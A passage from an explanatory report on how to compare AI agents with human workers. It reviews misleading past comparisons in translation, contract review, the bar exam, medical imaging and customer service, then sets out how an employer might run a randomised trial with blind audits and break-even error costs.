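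Averages are a poor guide to losses that nobody can undo. A firm can withdraw a wrong invoice but may not be able to recover a deleted archive. Suppose an agent saves $80 per task, but each task carries a one in 100,000 chance of a $2 million loss. That risk adds $20 to the expected cost of a task, so the agent still saves $60 on average. Over 10,000 tasks, however, the chance of at least one such loss is nearly 10 per cent, and a firm with $1 million in reserves would not survive it. The firm might do better to deny the agent permission to delete archives than to look for a more accurate agent.

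The formula also doesn't specify who pays for errors. Waymo counts all crashes regardless of fault, because fault is a legal question. That suits a measure of public safety, but a company's own costs depend heavily on who is liable. Suppose the firm in the client-report example only has to refund $2,000 when a client loses $20,000. Its expected loss is about $19 per report with the agent and $12 with professionals. The $80 saving easily covers the difference, so the firm would use the agent even though the firm and its clients together are worse off. If courts later made the firm pay in full, the agent would become a bad purchase even if its performance stayed the same. An employer who doesn't know who would be liable can calculate the loss both ways.

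### When weighting favours the AI

Weighting errors by severity makes AI look better on Waymo's figures, although people who ask for weighting often assume it will do the opposite. The figures imply about 3 serious-injury crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers over the same distance, and roughly 180 and 965 less serious ones respectively. Waymo's total is 82 per cent lower than the human one if every injury crash counts equally, and 91 per cent lower if a serious crash counts as much as 50 others. The weighted result rests on very few serious crashes, and Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

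Wu and colleagues answer critics of medical AI by asking "compared with what?" Human doctors also make severe errors, many of them omissions, and a patient who never gets the right test may never find out. Records of complaints or lawsuits would miss most of these cases. The same problem affects office work. Companies log what their agents do, but few check old spreadsheets for mistakes by staff. In GDPval, experts rated the severity of GPT-5's failures but not the professionals'. An employer who compares a careful audit of the agent with the errors that staff happened to report will overestimate the agent's risk relative to staff.

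Delaying deployment can also cause harm. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that compared deploying automated cars when they are slightly safer than people with waiting until they are much safer. In the model, deploying early prevented more harm. The argument depends on the cars being safer on the roads where they drive, and the comparison of surface streets did not establish this for freeways.

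An employer can test the argument by having the same people grade agent and human work without knowing which is which. In the consultants' experiment, 40 per cent of those using AI gave wrong answers, compared with 15.5 per cent of those without it, so AI added 24.5 wrong answers per 100. Judging the AI against a perfect score would have attributed all 40 to it.

### Who should set the weights?

Wu and colleagues use fixed weights in the revised NOHARM score that count a moderate harm 8 times as much as a mild one and a severe harm 24 times as much. They chose these numbers because slightly different weights would rank the models in almost the same order. This stability is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is three times as bad as a moderate one. At these weights, four moderate harms count for more than one severe harm. A patient who would accept four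 moderate harms to avoid a severe one would weigh them the other way.

Lijo refuses to choose a weight. He argues that a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide should not have the same price, and that any default would be arbitrary. The break-even error cost lets readers apply their own price. This works well for a firm that knows its business and bears its own losses. It is less useful to someone who needs a single score to compare 20 models, or to people outside the firm whom the errors could harm.

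Specialists know best what an error is likely to do, but they don't necessarily know how much the person affected would mind. The NOHARM raters were told to ignore financial harm, and their judgements reflect how doctors practise at academic medical centres. An uninsured patient might give an unnecessary $3,000 scan a much higher weight than the raters did.

Getting graders to agree on the grades is another difficulty. On actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the NOHARM raters were within two points of one another 95.5 per cent of the time. AI graders would be much cheaper, but *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes a panel of AI models for grading medical answers, cites a study in which different models' absolute scores hardly agreed, at 0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI graders in NOHARM agreed much better with one another and with people,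 probably because specialists had already fixed the severity of each action and the graders only had to check whether an answer included the action.

A company can publish a separate figure for each grade of severity, as Waymo does for injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries. Readers can then apply whatever weights they think right. But choosing the categories is also a kind of weighting, because anything outside them counts for nothing. Waymo's table leaves out incidents in which a car enters a work zone and hits nobody, yet the California regulator considered a series of these serious enough to close the freeways to the whole fleet.

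## Where have such comparisons misled before?

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. By the end of August, two other groups had retested the same translations and found that the professionals were better. Few comparisons are retested so quickly, because retesting takes money, experts and access to the original data. The cases below were either retested or put to the test by later events.

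### A tie on single sentences

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, asked bilingual crowd workers to score translated sentences from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translations averaged 68.5. They defined "human parity" as no statistically significant difference between such scores, and did not claim that the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text.

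In some ways the test was fair to the human translators. The team doubted the quality of an existing set of human translations of the same articles, so it ordered new ones from a translation company. The old set scored only 62.1 in the same evaluation, and the machine would have beaten it easily. The team also published its data, which both re-evaluations used.

The crowd workers saw sentences in random order, so they could not notice errors that only show up across a whole article. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators which of two translations conveyed the Chinese more accurately, both for single sentences and for complete articles.

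| What the translators read | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The difference on single sentences could be due to chance, but the preference for the human on whole articles was statistically significant. In one six-sentence article, the machine gave the same phone app three different names. A reader who sees only one of those sentences can't notice the inconsistency.

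The test material also favoured the machine. Toral, Castilho and colleagues point out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) that half of the "Chinese" sentences were originally English. A human had translated them into Chinese for an earlier competition, and Microsoft's system translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and so easier for a machine to translate. When Toral and colleagues separated the two halves, the human translation was clearly better on original Chinese, while the machine was slightly ahead on the rest. Microsoft's own scores showed the same pattern, with a human lead of about 5 points out of 100 on original Chinese. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine than bilingual researchers did.

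*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), a joint follow-up, counted errors in 150 sentences. The machine made at least one error in 118 of them, the professional in 81, and a second translation company in 103. The company's editors had polished the English so heavily that they often dropped information, and raters judging whole articles did not significantly prefer its accuracy to the machine's. Microsoft's claim of equal accuracy might have passed the stricter test if Microsoft had hired that company. These studies used only four or five raters at a time, and one person classified the errors.

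The claim's clearest practical effect was to change how researchers test translation. In 2019 the field's main annual competition, WMT, switched to texts originally written in the source language and let raters see the surrounding document. An English-to-Czech system that had beaten the human translation under the old rules then did significantly worse than a human.

Machines have since improved enough to do well on the harder test. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used professional annotators, whole documents and original texts, many of them chosen for difficulty. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. The claim of parity was premature in 2018, but machines now outperform human translations in several languages. The best systems still struggle with unusual input and specialist terms.

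Readers could easily make the opposite mistake with *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026). In one of its 3,456 examples, two nurses share the men's 100-metre record, and leading models use a feminine word for "nurse" when translating the sentence into Czech. An example qualifies only if at least eight of ten machine translations fail and the contributor's own translation passes, so humans succeed every time by design. The researchers say the examples are not typical, so the machines' failure rate on them doesn't show how often they fail on ordinary documents.

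### Twenty lawyers and five contracts

In February 2018 LawGeex, a start-up that sold contract-review software, published the results of a contest in which its software and 20 American lawyers looked for legal issues in five non-disclosure agreements, contracts that oblige a company to keep information secret. According to Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Hits 94% Accuracy in NDA Review vs 85% for Human Lawyers* (2018), the lawyers took 92 minutes on average and the software took 26 seconds, a naive speed ratio of 212.

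LawGeex said that AI had "overtaken top lawyers", but its own figures did not support this. In the company's press release, reproduced in AALS's *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals*, the best lawyer and the software both scored 94 per cent for accuracy. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reports that the best-performing lawyers did better than the software. The worst lawyer scored 67 per cent, so a client's gain in accuracy would have depended heavily on which lawyer the software replaced.

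The accuracy score combined two measures. Recall is the share of the real issues that someone finds, and precision is the share of their reported issues that are real. The score was

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer who finds every issue can score 94 per cent even if 11 per cent of their flags are false alarms. A reviewer who raises no false alarms but misses 11 per cent of the issues gets the same score. A company that signs whatever the software approves would much prefer the first reviewer.

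Best Practice AI's *Professional Services* lists five contracts, each two to five pages long, all from a public collection of documents from the energy company Enron. Results from five short, similar agreements are weak evidence about longer or less standard contracts. Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, also wrote in Adams on Contract Drafting's *Automated Review of Contracts* that the issues were very broad. A lawyer who notices that an agreement restricts the hiring of the other side's staff still has to decide whether the restriction is acceptable and how to change it.

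Adams also thought that a careful company would give its reviewers a checklist, while the participants had to rely on experience, though Artificial Lawyer reports that they did have a set of clause definitions. Adams headed a division of LegalSifter, a competitor of LawGeex, but anyone can check his objections against the published design.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on the contest, argued that it might understate the software's advantage. The lawyers in the study concentrated on the task, whereas lawyers at work may leave a contract at the bottom of a pile or read it hurriedly at an airport. This is a good argument about accuracy and how long a client waits, but a weaker one about labour costs, since nobody is working on the contract while it sits in a pile.

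The 26 seconds also left out any human check of the software's findings. If a lawyer spent five minutes checking each agreement, the five would take about 25 minutes, and the speedup would be 3.6 times instead of 212 times. LawGeex had hoped its technology would do nearly all of the work, but it took on staff for quality checks and advice as its larger corporate clients asked for more, according to Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex* (2022). That made the business harder to expand.

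In September 2022 the company split in two and said about a third of its staff would leave. A year later LegalSifter (2023) took over dozens of its corporate clients. These events don't prove that the contest's figures were wrong or that they caused the company's trouble. Its chief executive said the corporate business was profitable, and many start-ups were short of investment that year. But the need for human checkers shows that the clients were buying something the contest had not timed.

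Software has since become competitive on a harder legal task. In a contract-drafting test reported in LawSites' *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025), the best AI tool produced a reliable draft 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the best lawyer and 56.7 per cent for lawyers on average. The first two figures would fit a set of 30 tasks, in which case the tool beat the best lawyer by one draft. Asked what would make them use AI more, 35 per cent of respondents put easier checking of its output first and 21 per cent put accuracy first.

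### Which candidates did GPT-4 beat?

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law in the United States, with a score around the top 10 per cent of candidates. Its score of 298 out of 400 was enough to pass in every state that uses the exam, but the claim about its percentile was weaker.

A percentile also depends on who else sat the exam. Eric Martínez, then at MIT, showed in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 2024 that the 90th percentile applied to a comparison with candidates who sit the exam in February. Many of them had failed in July, and they score much lower than candidates as a whole. He also estimated where the same result would rank in other groups.

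| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | – |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The candidates who passed are the group closest to the lawyers a client might otherwise hire. GPT-4 was about average overall compared with them, but weak on the essays, the part of the exam that most resembles legal writing. Martínez also questioned the essay marks because the graders had not followed the official procedure. His percentiles for first-time candidates and for those who passed depend on statistical assumptions, since the exam's organisers do not publish full score distributions.

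GPT-4's bar exam percentile appeared in a lot of news coverage about the future of lawyers, though it is hard to trace any staffing decision to it. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that its rank no longer matters, but the choice of comparison group still does. A newer model's percentile would also fall if practising lawyers replaced repeat candidates in that group.

### Medical images, and a comparison that held up

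By the late 2010s many papers reported that AI could read medical images as well as doctors. Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues reviewed 82 of these studies in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2019. Only 14 had tested the AI and health professionals on the same images and taken those images from outside the dataset used to build the AI. In those 14, the AI detected 87.0 per cent of disease cases and the professionals 86.4 per cent. The AI cleared 92.5 per cent of healthy cases and the professionals 90.5 per cent.

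AI and the professionals performed similarly in the better studies, but most studies could not have shown this. In most studies, the professionals also saw only the image, without the patient history they would have in a clinic. Similarly, the doctors in the MAI-DxO study had to work without books or colleagues.

Myura Nagendran and colleagues were more critical in a 2020 *BMJ* review of 81 non-randomised studies comparing AI with clinicians. Nine of the studies followed patients forward in time, and six took place in a real clinical setting. The median study compared the AI with just four experts. In 61 of the 81 papers, the abstract said that the AI was at least as good as clinicians, and only 31 papers called for further prospective trials. A hospital that read the abstracts would have been far more confident than the evidence justified, although the review did not record which hospitals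 acted on them.

The MASAI trial in Sweden was a later study of the kind that had been missing. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the country's standard process, in which two radiologists read every screening mammogram, or to one in which AI first scored the images for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist then read most of the images, with the AI's support, and two read those with the highest scores.

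| | Standard process | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False alarms | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The AI process needed 44 per cent fewer readings, a ratio of 1.8. Early results in 2023, from 80,000 women, had shown almost the same saving. The AI process also found more cancers, but that is not necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The last row gives the number of cancers that came to light after a clear screening. The final results in January 2026 showed no increase in these, which addresses part of that concern.

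This comparison held up in part because its claim was modest and covered a whole process. But the trial counted readings rather than hours, and left out the price of the software. The saving also depends on Sweden's rule that two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States usually only one does, so the same process would save no readings there.

### Klarna's 700 agents

The Swedish payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its new AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In its first month the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25 per cent fewer repeat enquiries, and solved their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.

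The two headline figures measure different things. If 700 agents each worked 160 hours a month, they would have about 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. If each conversation took 11 minutes of work, handling them all would have required over 2,600 agents, so the 11 minutes probably include time when the customer was waiting or the agent was dealing with other chats. The ratio of 5.5 is a much better measure of the customer's wait than of the labour saved.

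The earlier average may also have included harder problems. Suppose two thirds of chats were simple and took 5 minutes, while the rest took 23, so the old average was 11 minutes. An assistant that settles the simple chats in 2 minutes is 2.5 times as fast on those chats, but comparing its time with the old average makes it look 5.5 times as fast. With only the harder chats left, the human agents' average would rise to 23 minutes even though they were working no slower. Klarna did not publish times by type of enquiry, so outsiders can't tell how large this effect was.

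Klarna stopped most hiring and relied more on the assistant. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising the work, and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people for a pilot scheme so that customers could always reach a human.

The assistant went on handling most enquiries after this, although many reports concluded that it had failed. In November 2025 Klarna said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The company admitted that quality had fallen, but it did not publish satisfaction scores that would show whether the cause was the assistant's answers, the difficulty of reaching a person or something else. The original claim could have been roughly right about the volume of work and still a poor basis for deciding how many people to keep.

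### 45 jobs and 2,000 calls a week

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, an AI system that answers phone calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. In August it reversed the cuts and apologised to the staff.

A simple calculation would have raised doubts about the cuts. Forty-five people working 38 hours each have 1,710 hours a week, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. If a call takes ten minutes of an employee's time, the reduction would free about nine people. The published figure alone could not justify the cuts, though the 45 employees may have had other duties and the bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later.

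The bank said that its assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant. The Finance Sector Union, which had taken the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls. If so, the comparison left out work that had moved to other employees.

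Without the call records, no one can tell whether the bot performed badly. It could have handled all 2,000 calls well while demand rose for other reasons. The reversal shows only that the bank misjudged how many people it needed, not that AI could not do the job.

### Under 5 per cent, for three weeks

On 16 June 2026, Dunham (2026) reported in a magazine for personnel managers that even the most advanced AI agents finished less than 5 per cent of real freelance projects. The article, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, took the figure from the Remote Labor Index and said it had "barely moved" since late 2025. By early July, the best result on the index was about 16 per cent.

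The article reported the leaderboard correctly, but the best agent on it used Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models were already on sale. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, and it scored 6.3 per cent when the Center for AI Safety published its result. Part of that increase may come from the more generous test set-up. Even so, "the most advanced AI agents" in June meant the most advanced of those that had already been tested, because human evaluation of 240 projects takes time.

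The article also included advice for employers from Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who worked on the index. She said that decisions should rest on existing proof, not projections, and recommended using agents to help people rather than replace them. She suggested that a 30-minute task might take 10 minutes with an agent's help, but the index has no data on that because it tests agents working alone.

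Her advice against full replacement still held after the new results, since the best agent failed on five projects out of six, but the impression that progress had stalled turned out to be wrong. An employer who postponed any trial of agents until the following year because of that impression would have relied on a figure that nearly quadrupled within a month. Waiting for proof is sensible when a wrong decision is hard to undo, but the proof should include the date it was gathered.

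### How old results stay in circulation

The LawGeex contest shows that people can keep citing a result after the technology it describes is out of date. Nine months after the study's publication, the World Economic Forum's *This AI outperformed 20 corporate lawyers at legal work* (2018) still presented it as recent. A year after that, the Law Society of Ireland's *Bots beat briefs in spotting contract loopholes* (2019) repeated a newspaper magazine's account that gave the number of lawyers as five instead of 20, with the accuracy scores and the 26-second time unchanged. In May 2026, eight years after the contest, the website of Superlegal, a brand LawGeex created for small companies, was still promoting the "landmark study".

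Figures like these spread easily without the conditions behind them, because a headline has room for "94 per cent against 85" but not for a list of what the lawyers had to find. A company that won a contest also has a reason to keep advertising the result and little reason to pay for another contest. People who correct such claims rarely have a marketing department to publicise the correction.

Leaderboards also lead people to keep relying on old results. They show the date of the latest update more prominently than each model's release date, and readers can't tell a missing model from one that scored badly. The 15.8 per cent result that replaced "under 5 per cent" also belongs to an older model, whose maker has since released a successor.

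Corrections to these comparisons also go out of date. Läubli and colleagues were right about Microsoft's system in 2018, which translated one sentence at a time. Few people use such software now, so their finding is no longer good evidence that machines cannot keep a name consistent across an article. Their lesson about how to measure translation quality still applies.

### The faults that recur

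The table counts the faults in the seven cases that misled people, which do not include the mammography trial. One case can have several faults.

| Fault | Cases | Number out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| The test covered only part of the work | Translation, contracts, bar exam, medical imaging | 4 |
| The human baseline was a poor match | Contracts, bar exam, medical imaging, Klarna | 4 |
| The measure of quality missed important problems | Translation, contracts, Klarna | 3 |
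| The sample of people or tasks was very small | Contracts, medical imaging | 2 |
| Human work around the AI was missing | Contracts, Commonwealth Bank | 2 |
| Newer systems had already overtaken the ones tested | Freelance projects | 1 |

Some entries in the table are judgements. Klarna's baseline is marked as a poor match because its old average probably included harder enquiries, and Commonwealth Bank's entry relies partly on the union's account. Comparisons may also leave out human work more often than the table suggests, because the translation, bar-exam and imaging studies measured quality and made no claim about labour, so they had no review time to omit.

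The counts cannot show how often comparisons go wrong in general, because the cases are not a random sample. They are included because they attracted attention and somebody later found a problem. Six of the seven made AI look better than it was, partly because companies announce results that favour their products and critics then check those announcements. When a firm privately tests an agent, concludes that it is too slow and drops it, the comparison is not published, and nobody learns whether the agent would have been worth buying.

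## What would a comparison fit for a deployment decision look like?

An employer can avoid most of the faults in these cases by comparing its current process with the AI-assisted workflow on its own work, and following both until someone uses the result.

A comparison should start from the decision it will inform. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to settle why they are testing before they choose a test, because the purpose shapes the rest of the evaluation. The firm's question should specify the work, the volume and the alternative. "Should the agent draft the 1,000 client reports our analysts write each year, with an analyst reviewing every draft?" does this, while "Should we use the agent?" is too vague. The firm should also write down in advance how large a saving would make it go ahead, since almost any saving looks like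 success after months of work on a trial.

### Which tasks, and who decides?

The tasks should come from the firm's own queue. Developers could hold tasks back from METR's second trial, but an employer can prevent this in its own comparison by drawing a random sample of incoming requests and fixing the list before anyone knows which process will handle each one. If somebody later abandons a task, it stays on the list and is recorded as abandoned.

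It also matters whether the firm samples tasks from before or after the agent arrived, because people change what they do once they have one. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The old day's work now takes six hours, a 1.33-fold gain. But the engineer switches to four documents and eight code changes a day, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, a 1.5-fold gain. The gain in the value of the work lies between the two, provided that people know how much AI speeds up each task and spend their time where it is worth most. If AI instead cuts a code change from five hours to one, the two gains are 1.67-fold and 3-fold, so the choice of period matters much more. A firm that wants to do its existing work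 with fewer people should sample tasks from before the agent arrived.

The firm should then assign each task to one of the processes at random, because staff who choose will tend to give the agent the tasks that suit it. The firm can also group tasks by expected length and randomise within each group, so that neither side gets the longer ones by luck. In METR's first trial, developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for the tasks that were randomly assigned to allow AI and 106 minutes for the others.

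*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine, economics and other fields, recommends choosing the unit of randomisation according to how participants affect one another. If colleagues share instructions for the agent or review each other's work, the firm should randomise whole teams. It will then need more data, because 200 tasks done by four teams provide less information than 200 tasks randomised individually. The guidelines also recommend checking that people follow the rules. Becker and colleagues examined 54 recordings of tasks on which they had forbidden AI and found that it was used in 3.

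### Time, errors and the blind audit

Everyone who works on a task should record their time, including the person who writes the request, the reviewer and any colleague who sends the work back. The record should stay open for a fixed period after delivery, perhaps two months, to include late corrections.

People seem to be much better at logging their hours than at judging how much AI speeds them up. The developers in METR's study misjudged AI's effect on their speed, but their logs and screen recordings gave similar results. On the same tasks, Becker and colleagues found a slowdown of 24 per cent using logged hours and 25 per cent using the length of the recordings. Logs become less reliable when people run several agents at once, so those users should note when they switch tasks.

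Once the work is finished, an auditor checks a random sample of deliverables from both processes without knowing which process produced each one. Lijo counts anything the task's owner would send back as an error. The firm can refine this by agreeing on grades of severity and their costs before the audit starts. It should also put all deliverables into the same template, because the layout may reveal which ones the agent produced. The human process needs the same documentation as the agent's, and Wei and colleagues provide a checklist for this.

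### The invented example, completed

Suppose a firm runs this trial on the invented task that takes a professional six hours and costs $360, while an agent takes six minutes and costs $3. In the trial, writing the request takes 20 minutes, reviewing the draft takes 90 minutes, and a professional has to redo 30 per cent of the tasks from scratch. These figures are also invented, and they replace the assumptions in earlier versions of the example.

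| Average per task | By hand | Assisted workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | – | 20 minutes |
| Agent's running time | – | 6 minutes |
| Doing or redoing the task | 360 minutes | 108 minutes |
| Review | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Total time | 390 minutes | 224 minutes |
| People's time at $60 an hour | $390 | $218 |
| Inference | – | $3 |
| Escaped errors at $5,000 each | $100 (2%) | $200 (4%) |
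| Total cost | $490 | $421 |

The assisted workflow takes 224 minutes and costs $221 before escaped errors, while the professional takes 360 minutes and costs $360. The speed and cost ratios therefore fall from 60 and 120 to about 1.6 each. Counting the 30 minutes spent reviewing the professional's work raises both to between 1.7 and 1.8. Including escaped errors then lowers the cost ratio to about 1.2, because they are twice as common with the agent.

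The firm saves $69 per task, so it needs about 725 tasks to recover a set-up cost of $50,000. That takes nearly nine months at 1,000 tasks a year but more than seven years at 100. If somebody also spends 30 minutes reviewing each task that a professional has redone, the average cost per task rises by $9 and the firm needs about 833 tasks to recover the set-up cost.

The break-even error cost, at which extra errors cancel the savings, is

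($390 − $221) / (0.04 − 0.02) = $8,450

If an escaped error costs $10,000 instead of $5,000, the task costs $590 by hand and $621 with the agent, so the firm should keep its current process. Changing other inputs can also reverse the result. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves out the set-up cost.

| Input | Trial result | Saving disappears at |
|---|---|---|
| Time to do the task by hand | 360 minutes | 261 minutes |
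| Review of the agent's draft | 90 minutes | 159 minutes |
| Tasks redone from scratch | 30% | 49% |
| Escaped errors with the agent | 4% | 5.4% |
| Cost of an escaped error | $5,000 | $8,450 |
| Inference | $3 | $72 |

The agent would still save money if inference cost 20 times as much, but 14 more escaped errors per 1,000 tasks would wipe out the saving. A weak audit can miss those errors. An auditor who catches only half of all errors will report rates of 1 per cent for the professionals and 2 per cent for the agent, when the true rates are 2 and 4. If each error costs $10,000, the firm will then calculate a saving of $69 per task when it is really losing $31.

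### How sure can the firm be?

With 200 tasks on each side, error rates of 2 and 4 per cent mean four errors by hand and eight with the agent. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 3.3 points either way. Even if every other figure is exact, the result could range from a saving of $236 per task to a loss of $98. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 2 and 4 per cent with the usual statistical test, the firm would have to audit about 1,140 deliverables on each side.

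Differences in time are often easier to detect, but detecting small ones still takes many tasks. Lijo calculates that METR's first trial, with 246 tasks, could reliably detect an effect of about 25 per cent, and that detecting an effect of 10 per cent would have taken about 1,350 tasks. The calculation also has to allow for similarities between tasks done by the same person. In his simulations with 16 workers, intervals meant to contain the true effect 95 per cent of the time did so only 88 per cent of the time when the analysis ignored who had done each task.

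A firm needs less certainty than a scientific journal. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which is stricter than usual. An employer that can cancel a monthly subscription may sensibly act on a probable saving, but it should ask for stronger evidence before dismissing the people who could do the work by hand.

### Three averages that can disagree

The same trial can show that an agent makes work slower, faster or neither, depending on how the results are averaged. Suppose one task takes 1 hour by hand and 2 hours with the agent, while another takes 10 hours by hand and 5 with the agent. The agent cuts total time from 11 hours to 7. But the ratios of agent time to manual time are 2 and 0.5, which have an arithmetic mean of 1.25 (slower) and a geometric mean of 1 (no change).

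| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | (2/1 + 5/10) / 2 = 1.25 | 25% slower |
| Geometric mean of ratios | √(2 × 0.5) = 1 | No difference |
| Ratio of means | (2 + 5) / (1 + 10) = 0.64 | 36% faster |

The first two summaries give both tasks equal weight, although one is ten times as long. The ratio of means compares total hours, so long tasks count for more. A manager estimating how many hours the agent will save needs the ratio of means, while a worker who wants to know what to expect on a typical task may prefer the geometric mean.

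METR's first trial shows the difference on real data. The trial's headline slowdown of 19 per cent is a geometric mean, while the 24 per cent slowdown in Lijo's re-analysis is a ratio of means.

Long tasks do not seem to explain this gap, since Lijo found little evidence that AI's effect depended on a task's expected length. The times were more spread out when developers could use AI, and a few very slow tasks add more to the total than a few very quick ones subtract. The spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm of time, after adjusting for the developers' forecasts) was 0.66 with AI and 0.60 without. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the ratio of means should be about

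1.188 × e^((0.66² − 0.60²) / 2) = 1.23

or 23 per cent slower, which is close to the 24 per cent in the data. Becker and colleagues had defined the slowdown as a ratio of means, but the regression they used gives that ratio only if the spread is the same with and without AI. Their simpler checks gave similar results, and the gap between 19 and 24 per cent is small beside the uncertainty in either figure. Lijo's interval for the 24 per cent runs from almost zero to 53.

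Nobody can calculate the mean of ratios from METR's data, because developers did each task only once, either with AI or without. A trial like this can give only a range for that mean.

### When can a firm stop reviewing?

Before a firm drops the 90-minute review, it has to decide what error rate it could accept in unreviewed drafts. The review costs $90, and finding a $5,000 error saves $4,640 after the $360 redo. Even a review that catches every error therefore saves money only if more than about 1.9 per cent of drafts contain one. A cautious firm might require a rate below 1 per cent.

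To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the firm needs an unbroken run of clean audits, like the 150 or so test tasks that were enough for a rate of 2 per cent. For any rate q, the chance of k clean audits in a row, (1 − q)^k, must be no more than 5 per cent:

k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q

For q = 1 per cent, the approximation gives 300 audits and the exact formula gives 299. At 90 minutes each, the audits take about 450 hours and cost roughly $27,000. A firm that already reviews every draft can use those reviews instead, provided they are thorough. If reviewers notice half of the errors, 299 clean reviews show only that the error rate is below 2 per cent.

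The firm has to set the number of audits in advance. If it starts counting again after each error, even an agent that is wrong 1 per cent of the time will eventually produce 299 clean drafts in a row. A good agent, with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, still has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. The firm could plan to allow one error instead, but would then need 473 audits.

The drafts should be independent examples of the work the agent will do. Lijo's AI drafter wrote 140 briefs without an error, which by this formula puts its error rate below 2.1 per cent. But the briefs used only 20 sets of company documents, so he considers it generous to count them as 140 separate tests. Clean audits of one kind of report also provide little evidence about another kind, and the count restarts when the model changes.

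### Is a trial worth the delay?

Large trials can be slow. METR (2026) describes one that tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. It had 153 participants, cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. However, most of the costs were fixed, and adding another model is easy once the participants are in place.

An employer already has the people and the tasks, so its trial can be much smaller. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 scientific papers in 50 sessions, half with an agent and half without AI. The sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long. Each session was limited to three hours, so the participants spent at most 150 hours on the trial.

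The time limit probably made the agent's advantage look smaller, because people reached it in five of the 25 sessions without AI and in none with the agent. But nobody checked whether the reproductions were correct, so the study reports the time saved but no error rate, and a laboratory could not use it to calculate a break-even error cost.

For the firm with the client reports, auditing 400 deliverables at 90 minutes each would cost $36,000. If the estimate is right, the agent would save $69,000 a year at 1,000 tasks a year, so the audit could be worthwhile. At 100 tasks a year the audit would not be worthwhile, and the firm can tell without a trial that recovering $50,000 in set-up costs would take years.

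The model may also be out of date before the trial ends. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running trials of how AI affects people's performance. The specialists described changing models and shifting human baselines as recurring problems, and their proposed remedies included keeping fixed versions of a model for testing. A firm can ask its supplier not to change the version during the trial, then repeat the measurements every six months, after the model changes, or when routine checks find more errors than expected.

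Repeating the comparison for a new model can be cheaper, because the new model doesn't change the six hours the work takes by hand or the cost of an escaped error. The firm mainly has to remeasure review time, redone tasks and escaped errors. It should still do a few tasks by hand each time, in case the work or the staff have changed.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) puts less emphasis on a single precise estimate. It recommends observing participants directly to learn how people and AI systems interact, because the systems change quickly. For example, if a firm finds that most failed drafts relied on an outdated price list, it can fix the list and benefit whichever model it uses. The paper also accepts that, all else being equal, a larger study is more likely to capture important interactions. A firm still needs numbers to decide how many people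 to employ.

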